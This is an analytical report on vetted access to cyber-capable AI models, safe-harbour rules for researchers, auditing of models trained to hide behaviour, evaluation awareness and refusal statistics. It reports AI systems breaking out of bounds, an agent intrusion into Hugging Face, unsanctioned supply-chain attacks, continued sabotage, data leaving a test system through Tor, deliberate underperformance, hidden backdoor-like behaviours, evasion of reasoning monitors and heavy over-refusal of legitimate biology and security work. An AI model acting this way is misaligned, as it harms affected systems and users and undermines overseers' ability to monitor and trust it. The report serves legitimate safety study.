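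Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show a professional accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A small firm with neither must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. Approval covers only a firm's own systems and independent bug hunting, so a company that tests its clients' networks needs a second approval for that service.

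Glasswing's results are the best public evidence of how useful such access is. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software, and reviewers have rated more than 33,000 of the total as critical or high severity. The partner count comes from a survey of some partners, who classified their findings differently, and nobody knows how many flaws the same teams would have found with a public model. The flaws also remain a risk until someone fixes them. Two days after merging the programmes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

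### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI uses a set of rules called Trusted Access for Cyber to decide who gets its less restricted cyber models. It supplies these models and other tools through a wider programme called Daybreak. According to its help pages from June 2026, OpenAI considered the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. A contract or purchase did not guarantee access. Approved users could work only on systems they owned or had permission to test, and could not resell their access or build it into products for customers.

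In August OpenAI introduced Blue and Red. Individuals and organisations can apply for both, and the company recommends that most defenders start with Blue. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) links the change to the high refusal rates defenders were getting from leading models.

Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that only selected Red customers received the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5, with the rest to follow over the coming weeks. By default, API requests must come from networks that OpenAI has approved. On the same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer and gave more organisations and individual researchers in Blue early access to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship general model.

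OpenAI gives only rough numbers of participants. In April it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to SecurityBrief US. In November it still put the number of security professionals in Daybreak at "thousands", as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports. These figures don't show how many applicants OpenAI turned away.

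### Biology

Anthropic's programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so approval does not help a virologist. OpenAI announced separate access for life scientists in 2025 and described the terms in the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI would assess an institution's biosafety controls, security and intended use, then stop blocking dual-use answers for approved work, while still blocking answers that would help anyone build a weapon, including approved users.

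Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy, which set out the protections its models needed, similarly allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users in general. Other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and stored logs, had to give an equal level of assurance.

Biologists can often show their purpose more easily than security researchers, because many already work under a biosafety committee that reviews their experiments, and a developer can ask for the committee's approval as evidence. But giving access to the wrong person could do more harm in biology. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of an attack, while a new pathogen may spread for months before anyone has a vaccine. That justifies admitting fewer people in biology and keeping weapons questions blocked even for them.

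### Stolen accounts, insiders and stored data

A stolen account works like a universal jailbreak, because it unlocks everything the account's tier permits. Suppose a programme has 5,000 accounts and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

OpenAI reports more attempts to misuse its models, including by hackers and by groups that want to copy them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

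Much of the security in these programmes is therefore meant to limit the damage from a theft. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, small devices that a thief cannot copy remotely. Anthropic is phasing out API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect to Claude. Until December 15, it allows Defense users only keys that expire within seven days.

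Insiders already have valid accounts, so these measures do little against them. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher tiers and limits the number of users. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces in the Claude Console lose access until it removes someone. OpenAI's contract makes an applicant's answers and attestations part of the agreement, which gives the company clearer grounds to act against someone who lied. Neither company can predict whether an applicant who answered honestly will later misuse the access.

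Monitoring can catch some of this misuse, but only if the developer keeps records. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models. OpenAI's June terms did not include zero data retention by default. Retention creates a risk for security teams, because their conversations may describe unfixed flaws that a thief who reached the stored records could exploit. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but had not made this option generally available by early December.

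Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI tested for this by giving its cyber models a difficult task in an environment with other services that were easy to break into but out of bounds. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations from GPT-6 Cyber. The test imitates an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so it may poorly predict how the models behave in situations that their training did not anticipate.

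### Access for people who test the safeguards

Cyber programmes admit people who want to use a model to work on software, so those who want to study the model itself usually need a different arrangement.

Government institutes get the deepest access. Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute several early versions of its classifiers, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The institutes found vulnerabilities before and after Anthropic deployed the system, and the company used their findings to improve it. OpenAI gave both institutes GPT-5.4-Cyber, its first cyber model of 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK.

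Developers also contract private evaluators, who depend on them for access and often for income, and so have a reason to be lenient. Evaluators still sometimes disagree with developers in public. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, while Irregular, a security laboratory named in the model's system card, found the two broadly comparable except on long multistep tasks.

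Bug bounties admit more people and pay them only for results, but the developer can keep the findings private. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biology safeguards, selected the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A contest like this helps the developer fix its safeguards, but outsiders learn little about how they failed.

OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes that give researchers free credit to use their models. The credit pays for ordinary access, so it helps a student who cannot afford thousands of replies but leaves the filters in place.

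### The safe-harbour proposal

Someone who attacks a model without the developer's permission may be breaking its terms of service. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers protect such people with a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under the technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend the researcher's account. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

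An automated system that bans accounts can't detect good faith, so the proposal would have people outside the company help judge it. A university or non-profit could vouch for researchers before they start, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension.

A promise not to ban researchers for attempting jailbreaks is a smaller concession than vetted access, because the filters stay on. But a criminal could pose as a researcher to get more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success and the developer banned accounts after 100 attempts, the criminal would succeed about 10% of the time. With 2,000 attempts, the chance would be about 86%. Extending the promise to everyone who claims to be a researcher would therefore weaken the safeguards much more than limiting it to people with a sponsor.

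Developers and governments have adopted parts of the idea. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its legal promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. The promise protects researchers from lawsuits but not necessarily from account bans. In October 2024, US copyright officials rejected a request to exempt AI safety testing from the law against bypassing digital locks. This was partly because they attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control over accounts rather than to that law.

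Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, its reasoning. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

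On paper, this covers both parts of the 2024 proposal and several of the tools that outside researchers have lost. But the code is voluntary, exempts models similar to ones already judged safe, and lets each developer set the criteria for choosing evaluators. A critic whose application fails can still use an ordinary account, but risks losing it like any other user.

### Who gets left out

A freelance penetration tester cannot get Anthropic's Red Team Access, however good their record, because individuals qualify only for Defense Access. A new testing firm may have to wait until it is a year old. Anthropic has reason to prefer organisations, because they can supervise their staff and control staff devices, and they have a reputation to lose. But these rules favour established companies over people who may do equally good work.

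Applicants in poorer countries face more obstacles. Professional certificates cost money, and an unfamiliar company register is harder for a reviewer in California to check. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says the company also considers the legal environment where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Those are sensible security concerns, but they could count against an honest hospital because of a government it cannot change.

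Rules also differ between developers. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI supplies NATO's communications agency, and OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* also lists cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access. An applicant wrongly rejected by one company may succeed at another, so the mistake does less harm.

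Developers have answered the complaint about unequal access mainly with money and services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic offers free scans to open-source projects, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI also lets security companies build its cyber models into their own products and services, as its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains.

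These replies are good ones for a small water company, which needs someone to find its flaws and has little use for an unfiltered model. They are less helpful to a freelancer who fails the eligibility rules, since a subsidy lowers the price but does not change who qualifies. They don't help someone who wants to study the model.

Some security researchers object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download an open model and remove its safeguards. They are right about tasks that open models already do well. The case for vetting is much stronger for abilities that only the newest closed models have.

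The hardest objection to answer is that developers choose who evaluates their models. Government institutes partly answer it because they do not need a developer's money, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to want the UK institute's finding about Mythos 5 continuing sabotage. But a developer can still decline to renew an arrangement, and the public sees reports only from people who were given access. Letting universities approve some evaluators, as the 2024 proposal suggested for researchers' accounts, would weaken developers' control over who gets access without opening the model to everyone. Developers could also publish how many people apply, how many they reject and why, so that outsiders could check whether critics are accepted as often as supporters.

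## Whether hardened models reveal less when probed

Testers with an unfiltered model can measure things they cannot see through an ordinary account. Some parts of the broader claim that hardening makes models opaque have stronger evidence than others.

Direct evidence shows that filters hide what a model can do and that training can make a model's hidden tendencies harder to find. The evidence on training comes from models that researchers trained to deny those tendencies, so applying it to jailbreak resistance is an inference. Models also often recognise tests, which makes test results less informative, but it is unclear whether hardening contributes to this recognition.

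### What a filter hides

In cyber tests, Fable 5's classifiers fired so consistently that the system performed almost exactly like its fallback, Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore published no separate cyber capability scores for Fable 5 and instead tested Mythos 5, which has the same weights, with the safeguards off.

Mythos 5 built complete Firefox exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8, so a tester with access only to Fable 5 would have missed most of what the weights can do. In the OSS-Fuzz test on open-source software, Mythos 5 took control of a program's execution on 13 targets. Opus 4.8's best result was a single run two grades lower on a five-grade scale.

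A tester can sometimes correct for a filter. Let f be the share of tasks that the filter hands to the substitute, s the substitute's score, m the main model's score and o the score the tester sees. If the filtered tasks are no harder than the rest, then

o = (1 − f)m + fs, so m = (o − fs) / (1 − f).

With half the tasks filtered, a one-percentage-point error in o becomes a two-point error in m. With 99% filtered, it becomes a 100-point error, and the test gives no useful information about the main model. Fable 5's safeguards flagged more than 99% of its attempts at ExploitBench.

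A score with the filters on is still right for some purposes, because it measures what the public can get from the system. In Anthropic's simulated misuse attempts, for example, Fable 5 with its safeguards was less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8. But testers need the model without its filters to find out what an attacker would gain from a jailbreak or stolen weights.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, switches off developers' cyber classifiers for this reason, and stresses that its test conditions differ from what the public gets. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's classifiers were off during the test.

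This finding concerns what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. With the classifiers on, the system might have stopped the attacks, and testers might have learned only that it had blocked something. The rate in a simulation does not predict how often the public version would behave this way, but the result is a good reason to test for unprompted misbehaviour without filters as well as with them.

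Unfiltered tests can create security risks. On July 28, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The test ran with classifiers disabled and access to the open internet. The institute has since changed how it secures its evaluations and acknowledges that more work remains.

### Why a helpful-only model is an imperfect stand-in

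Switching off a filter leaves the model's own refusals in place. To avoid those refusals, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 in several chemical and biological tests, including expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helps people plan an attack. Anthropic could use the final Mythos 5 for its automated tests on novel weapons because refusals did not lower the scores in those tests.

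The helpful-only version came from an earlier point in training. Anthropic did not directly compare its performance with the final model's, but expected the two models to have broadly similar risk-relevant abilities. That is plausible because both came from the same training effort, but the final model may have gained skills after the earlier snapshot, and removing refusals may have changed other abilities.

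The helpful-only model also had not entirely stopped considering refusals. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 test transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. Of these, 1,700 came from the helpful-only version doing automated biology tests. A researcher then reviewed the nine transcripts that scored above a set level:

- in six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to make a full effort;
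- in two, it expressed an intention not to try too hard at getting DNA orders past safety screening;
- in one, a model considered gaming a benchmark and decided against it.

Eight of 1,700 is about 0.5%, and Anthropic thinks these cases had little effect on its conclusions. The model did not refuse or do materially worse in them, and it usually pointed out the weaknesses in its own work. Some of the most important tests also used harmless tasks, which gave the model no reason to hold back.

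These are good reasons to doubt that open reluctance distorted the results, but they are weaker evidence against hidden reluctance, because the grader could only find signs that appeared in the transcripts. A better check would give both versions difficult but harmless problems that require the same skills. If the helpful-only model did worse, its scores on dangerous tasks would probably be too low.

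Anthropic also ran a behavioural audit of the helpful-only version, using about 1,450 simulated investigations. Most safety-related behaviour changed little, but the model's actions matched its stated views less well. It would write that an AI should not cooperate with misuse, then cooperate with it. This fits the earlier research suggesting that a model's assessment of harm is partly separate from its decision to answer.

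A helpful-only model is therefore useful for estimating what an attacker could achieve. It is less useful for predicting how the released model will behave, because the developer has deliberately made the two behave differently.

### What models can report about themselves

A model that has learned from refusal training to decline unusual requests may also decline to describe its internal state, even if it could do so accurately.

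Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models by changing their activations and asking whether they noticed anything. To represent a word w, the experiment took a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about w" and subtracted the average for other words. The result, v_w, is a direction that stands for the word. The experiment then added it to the activations h while the model answered a question:

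h′ = h + αv_w,

where α sets the strength of the change. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked the model whether it detected one. A success had to be coherent, report an injection and name the right concept. The model also had to report the injection before it mentioned the word, so that it could not work out the answer by reading its own text.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Production models, the versions available to customers, made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. In a control experiment with Opus 4.1, injecting concepts did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the result.

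Lindsey compared the production models with helpful-only variants built on the same pretrained models. Some older production models were reluctant to take part, and their helpful-only variants did better. This is direct evidence that a developer's training can hide some of a model's ability to report on itself.

But some other helpful-only variants often claimed to detect an injection when there was none. Models with only pretraining also made many false reports, and none of them scored above zero once those reports were subtracted. A model that is more willing to answer can therefore give less reliable self-reports.

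Suppose a cautious model detects 20% of injections and never reports one falsely, while a more willing model detects 40% but also reports an injection in 30% of the trials without one. If half of all trials contain an injection, every positive report from the cautious model is right. For the willing model, the share is

40 / (40 + 30) ≈ 57%.

A researcher would get twice as many correct detections from the willing model but could trust each report much less.

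The comparison does not isolate refusal training, because the helpful-only variants were trained differently, with less emphasis on honesty as well as harmlessness. Weaker honesty training could therefore explain the false reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also reports that models can detect injected concepts, which gives the basic finding some support.

Some hardening might even improve self-reports. In another experiment, Lindsey forced models to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to. Models usually said the word was an accident, but Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept it as intentional if Lindsey had injected the matching concept before the reply. Injecting it afterwards had no such effect, which suggests that the model was using its earlier activations to judge what it had intended.

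According to Lindsey, models can notice text forced into their responses because they were trained against prefill jailbreaks. If so, this hardening also helps models report which words were their own. The experiment did not compare models with and without the training, so the explanation is an inference.

### Auditing models that deny their hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an investigator could find behaviour that a model had learned to deny. It used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gave only positive feedback to users from Anthropic.

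Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. At this stage the models often revealed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy.

The researchers therefore used an automated attacker to find prompts and prefills that produced confessions. Another model rewrote the replies to remove the revealing parts. The researchers then trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

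An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives the overall success rates for some of the tools.

| What the auditor could use | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 |
| Chat and many generated texts for the model to continue without a chat format | 58.0 |
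| Chat and many generated prompts that get the model to write the user's side | 53.2 |
| Chat and many generated prefills | 51.6 |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Chat and a push on the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three most successful tools had another model write a varied set of inputs. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Prefill therefore helped only when another model supplied the inputs, and removing it from public services would most affect researchers who know how to use it.

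How a model had been trained also made a large difference. Averaged across tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and then learned to deny it by imitating the rewritten replies. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and then learned to deny it through KTO. For this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Because the two groups also differ in how they learned the behaviour, the gap can't be attributed entirely to KTO.

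This is direct evidence that stronger training against confession can make a model harder to audit. All 56 models had some of this training, so the main results cannot show how much easier the audits would have been without it.

The method resembles jailbreak hardening in that both involve finding attacks that work and training on better replies, but it taught these models to withhold facts about themselves rather than dangerous help. Xue and colleagues found that refusals can spread to harmless requests that resemble the training data. An auditor's questions often resemble attacks, so jailbreak hardening could plausibly make audits harder too, but AuditBench does not test this.

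A direct test could start with a set of models that have hidden behaviours but no training to deny them. Researchers would give half of them ordinary jailbreak training and see whether auditors did worse on that half. If auditors did only slightly worse, the worry that jailbreak training hides a model's tendencies would be much weaker.

The audit results also depend on the auditor, Haiku 4.5, which never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes only a small part of a model's internal representations, which may make the behaviour easier to find than problems spread more widely through a model. Real audits could therefore be harder than these.

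Pushing models to disclose more can produce more false reports along with the true ones. Under honesty steering, which performed poorly, models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on it. Helpful-only models caused a similar problem in Lindsey's experiments.

### What researchers can learn despite refusals

A model can reveal a tendency without describing it. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, ordinary conversation was enough to find behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion, because the models displayed them in many replies.

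Behaviour that depends on the user is harder to notice. The auditor rarely found the bias towards Anthropic's researchers through chat alone. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then compared how it treated people from different companies. With this method, the auditor found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models that had imitated the rewritten replies, depending on how those models had learned the behaviour.

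Refusals are also worth studying. Weidener and colleagues used them to show that Anthropic's systems reacted to the type of protein design as well as to the organism. They could not have learned this from an unfiltered model.

Hardening can make average behaviour easier to measure if it makes a model more consistent. When a model complies with a share p of requests, the standard error of an estimate from n independent runs is

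√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 100 runs, the standard error of the measured compliance rate is 5 percentage points for a model that complies half the time and about 2.2 points for one that complies 5% of the time. The more consistent model needs only about a fifth as many runs for the same precision. But its failures are rarer, so a researcher who wants to study them has to run many more tests to collect enough examples.

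A jailbroken answer is good evidence of what a model can do, but it may not show what the model would do unprompted. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 sometimes continued sabotage that the test had started, but did not start any itself. According to the institute's findings in Anthropic's card, the continuation test still matters because small misaligned actions could grow into larger ones in real use. One misbehaving copy of a model might also spread its behaviour by writing text that other copies continue.

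Models are not especially good at keeping a secret when told to, either. Anthropic gave its models a password, told them never to reveal it, and had an investigator model try to extract it in 150 investigations per model. Mythos 5 was among the most resistant, but no model was particularly robust over long conversations. This is some reassurance about deliberate concealment, though a tendency learned in training may be harder to extract than a password in a model's instructions.

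Methods that read a model's internal activity can sometimes recover what its answers leave out. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models was sceptical of AI regulation, but the auditor found this in only one of 16 runs using chat. It found the scepticism in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words. Some tools that used only inputs and outputs did slightly better than the oracle.

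These methods were much less effective on models that had gone through KTO. On those models, white-box tools reduced the auditor's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average, so their value seems to depend heavily on how the model was trained. They also require access to the model's activations, which outside researchers have for open models but not usually for commercial ones.

### How well models recognise tests

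Evaluation awareness affects all of this evidence. In one test, Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner. Anthropic reports that the model's reasoning called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the evaluation would be.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of a developer's tests, the measured rate is 6%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. The later version would look less than half as risky, even though its behaviour in real use had not changed.

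The AI Security Institute's work on Mythos 5 shows why awareness of being tested is hard to measure. In more realistic test environments, the model never mentioned testing when it started the work itself, and mentioned it in 1.3% of cases when it continued earlier sabotage. But when the institute showed it real data alongside an artificial reproduction and asked which was which, it chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Opus 4.8 chose correctly 78% of the time, Mythos Preview 72% and Opus 4.7 60%.

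A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about testing during ordinary work. It may also notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore looked for evaluation awareness by using probes on the model's activations, asking the model afterwards how artificial the situation seemed, and using natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text.

All three measures were higher for suspicious scenarios, such as an agent finding instructions for escaping its sandbox, but they agreed only weakly on which tests the model had recognised. They may measure different kinds of awareness, or some may be inaccurate.

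Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. It used 200 scenarios, chosen partly because models often mentioned testing in them, and suppressed three directions in the model's activations that it associates with this awareness. One direction came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when someone is watching. Suppressing it made Mythos 5 mention testing less and misbehave more. The model accepted more claims of permission that it could not check and cooperated more with misuse, though it still rarely helped with weapons.

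Anthropic interprets the change as compliance with requests that the model would otherwise hedge on or refuse. If so, the model refuses some requests partly because it recognises a test, and tests may overstate how well it resists misuse in ordinary use. The effect is uncertain because the other two directions had smaller and less consistent effects, and some control directions with no relevant meaning changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount.

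### Whether hardening causes evaluation awareness

Safety training could teach a model to recognise tests. It rewards careful replies to many artificial and suspicious prompts, so the model could learn to recognise artificial prompts because doing so helps it earn the reward. A filter cannot have this effect, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

There is evidence that training can have this kind of effect. Anthropic found signs in the activations of another version of Mythos 5 that the model represented that it was being graded during coding exercises used in its training. These signs became more common as training continued, mainly in exercises where a model could exploit an automated grader. They were less common in transcripts of real use within Anthropic.

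Suppressing awareness of the grader made the model draw less attention to its own good conduct and to how well it followed instructions. It also lowered the model's reward, so this awareness had probably helped the model learn some superficial habits that graders liked. But the training exercises taught coding, and the version studied differed from the final model in important ways, so applying the result to jailbreak training remains an inference.

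The helpful-only Mythos 5 also recognised some tests. In one biology task, its reasoning identified the format as typical of an automated evaluation and gave this as one reason for helping. Recognising a test can therefore make a model refuse less as well as more.

This example shows that evaluation awareness can persist after a developer removes a model's refusals. Safety training could still be a cause, because Anthropic describes helpful-only variants as models whose harmlessness behaviour it has trained away. The model may have learned to recognise tests before Anthropic removed that behaviour.

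Evaluation awareness could also rise alongside hardening for other reasons. More capable models may be better at noticing unrealistic details, and developers tend to harden their most capable models most. Some tests involve situations so strange that a model might suspect it was being tested even if the situation were real.

A developer could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one receives jailbreak training. If the jailbreak-trained copy were better than the other at telling artificial conversations from real ones, hardening would be a cause. Comparing successive commercial models cannot settle the question, because their general ability and training change together.

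Developers warn against relying too heavily on good test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company plans to make its tests more realistic and keep monitoring models in real use as separate evidence.

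Monitoring observes models in real situations, but it often depends on reading their reasoning. Anthropic discloses that technical errors exposed Mythos 5's reasoning to training in a small fraction of episodes, which could teach a model to omit incriminating thoughts. It concludes that Mythos 5 is probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but no harder than Mythos Preview.

OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of that evidence comes from tests that instructed the models to evade monitoring, so it shows that they can do so, not that they tend to. OpenAI's alignment tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but evaluation awareness could affect those tests too.

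## How developers report resistance and refusals

A single system card can contain several refusal rates for the same model, because the rate depends on which prompts the developer chose and whether it left the filters on.

### Fable 5 on two services

For the Fable 5 card, Anthropic tested single messages in seven languages across 16 areas of its usage policy. In one test, all the messages were harmful, and Anthropic counted the replies that did not help with the harm. In the other, the messages touched on sensitive subjects but deserved an answer, and Anthropic counted the refusals. It tested every model through the API without a system prompt, and also tested the models available on claude.ai with the site's default instructions. The table gives percentages.

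| Model | Harmless replies to harmful prompts, API | Harmless replies to harmful prompts, claude.ai | Harmless prompts refused, API | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94 | 98.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09 | – | 0.03 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46 | 98.79 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.86 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71 | 98.29 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

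Through the API, the models that resisted harmful prompts best also refused harmless ones most often. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rates of both. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of resisting harmful prompts and tied for the lowest rate of refusing harmless ones. But these models differ in many other ways. Anthropic also averaged the Opus and Sonnet results over runs with and without reasoning, while the Fable and Mythos results come only from runs with reasoning.

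The two sets of results for Fable 5 make a cleaner comparison because the weights are the same. Per 10,000 harmful prompts, harmful replies fell from 306 through the API to 149 on claude.ai. Per 10,000 harmless prompts, refusals rose from 1 to 49. If both kinds of prompt were equally common, the claude.ai setup would add 48 wrongful refusals for every 157 harmful replies it prevented. If users sent 99 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects for every harmful one, it would add about 30 wrongful refusals for every harmful reply it prevented.

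The rise in refusals is too large to be due to chance. If the card's margins of error are 95% intervals and the prompts are independent, the 0.49% rate comes from roughly 38,000 replies, about 190 of them refusals. The 0.01% rate would then represent only a handful of refusals.

The trade-off on claude.ai was different for other models. Per 10,000 prompts of each kind, Opus 4.8 gave 133 fewer harmful replies on claude.ai than through the API and refused 14 more harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6 gave 58 fewer harmful replies and refused 51 more harmless prompts. On claude.ai, Fable 5 refused harmless prompts at the same rate as Opus 4.8 and gave slightly more harmful replies, so this test provides no evidence that the newer model balances resistance and access better.

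### What else changes on claude.ai

Some of the difference comes from the system prompt. Shortly before launch, Anthropic added an instruction to withhold doses, timing and combinations of illegal drugs, even when the user presents the request as a way to reduce harm. The company reports that this significantly improved the model's behaviour in the single-message test on claude.ai. The instruction may also account for some of the extra refusals, since someone who will take a drug anyway has a good reason to ask how much is dangerous.

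But the services differ in other ways too. Anthropic notes that classifier settings vary between them and that it updates these settings on a different schedule from its models. Fallback for flagged requests is automatic on claude.ai but not, by default, on the API. The description of the test does not include the API setting Anthropic used.

Fable 5's new classifiers cannot be the only cause of its extra refusals on the website, because Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 also refused more there and do not have those classifiers. Anthropic could identify the causes by running the same prompts under all four combinations of system prompt on or off and filters on or off.

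### Whether a fallback counts as a refusal

A refusal rate of 0.01% is hard to reconcile with what Fable 5's users and outside testers experienced. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long tasks.

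Anthropic counts an over-refusal when the model declines to engage with a harmless prompt. If a filter flags a basic question about proteins and Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5, arguably no model has declined, so the refusal rate could stay at zero. Anthropic does not state whether it counted such answers as refusals.

This probably explains less of the 0.01% than it seems to. Suppose Opus 4.8 had received a tenth of the harmless prompts and refused them at its average rate of 0.35%, while Mythos 5 refused the rest at its rate of 0.03%. The total would be about 0.06%, several times the measured rate. If the API had instead blocked flagged prompts and Anthropic had counted the blocks as refusals, the filters could have flagged only about one prompt in 10,000. Either way, the test prompts seem to have triggered the filters rarely. The estimate for fallbacks would be wrong if Opus 4.8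 refuses flagged prompts less often than its average rate.

The simplest explanation is therefore that the test and the complaints covered different topics. The test prompts span the whole usage policy, including violence and illegal drugs, whereas users complained mostly about biology, security and programming. A near-zero rate on the test prompts can be accurate and still be of no use to a biologist.

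Outside evaluators also have to decide how to score fallbacks. According to the same article, Artificial Analysis included the substitute's answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Agents' Last Exam separated out the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone.

Suppose Fable 5 completes 65 of 100 tasks without interruption and gets 52 right, and Opus 4.8 takes over the other 35 and gets 21 right. The score is 73% if Opus 4.8's answers count, which describes what a user with automatic fallback receives. It is 52% if the interrupted tasks count as failures, which fits a program with no fallback. On the uninterrupted tasks alone it is 80%, which is the closest of the three to Fable 5's own ability but is too high if the filters mostly interrupted harder tasks.

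Testers can make this choice only if they know when the system switched models. In Agents' Last Exam, the system switched mid-task and recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the response, so anyone who saved only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

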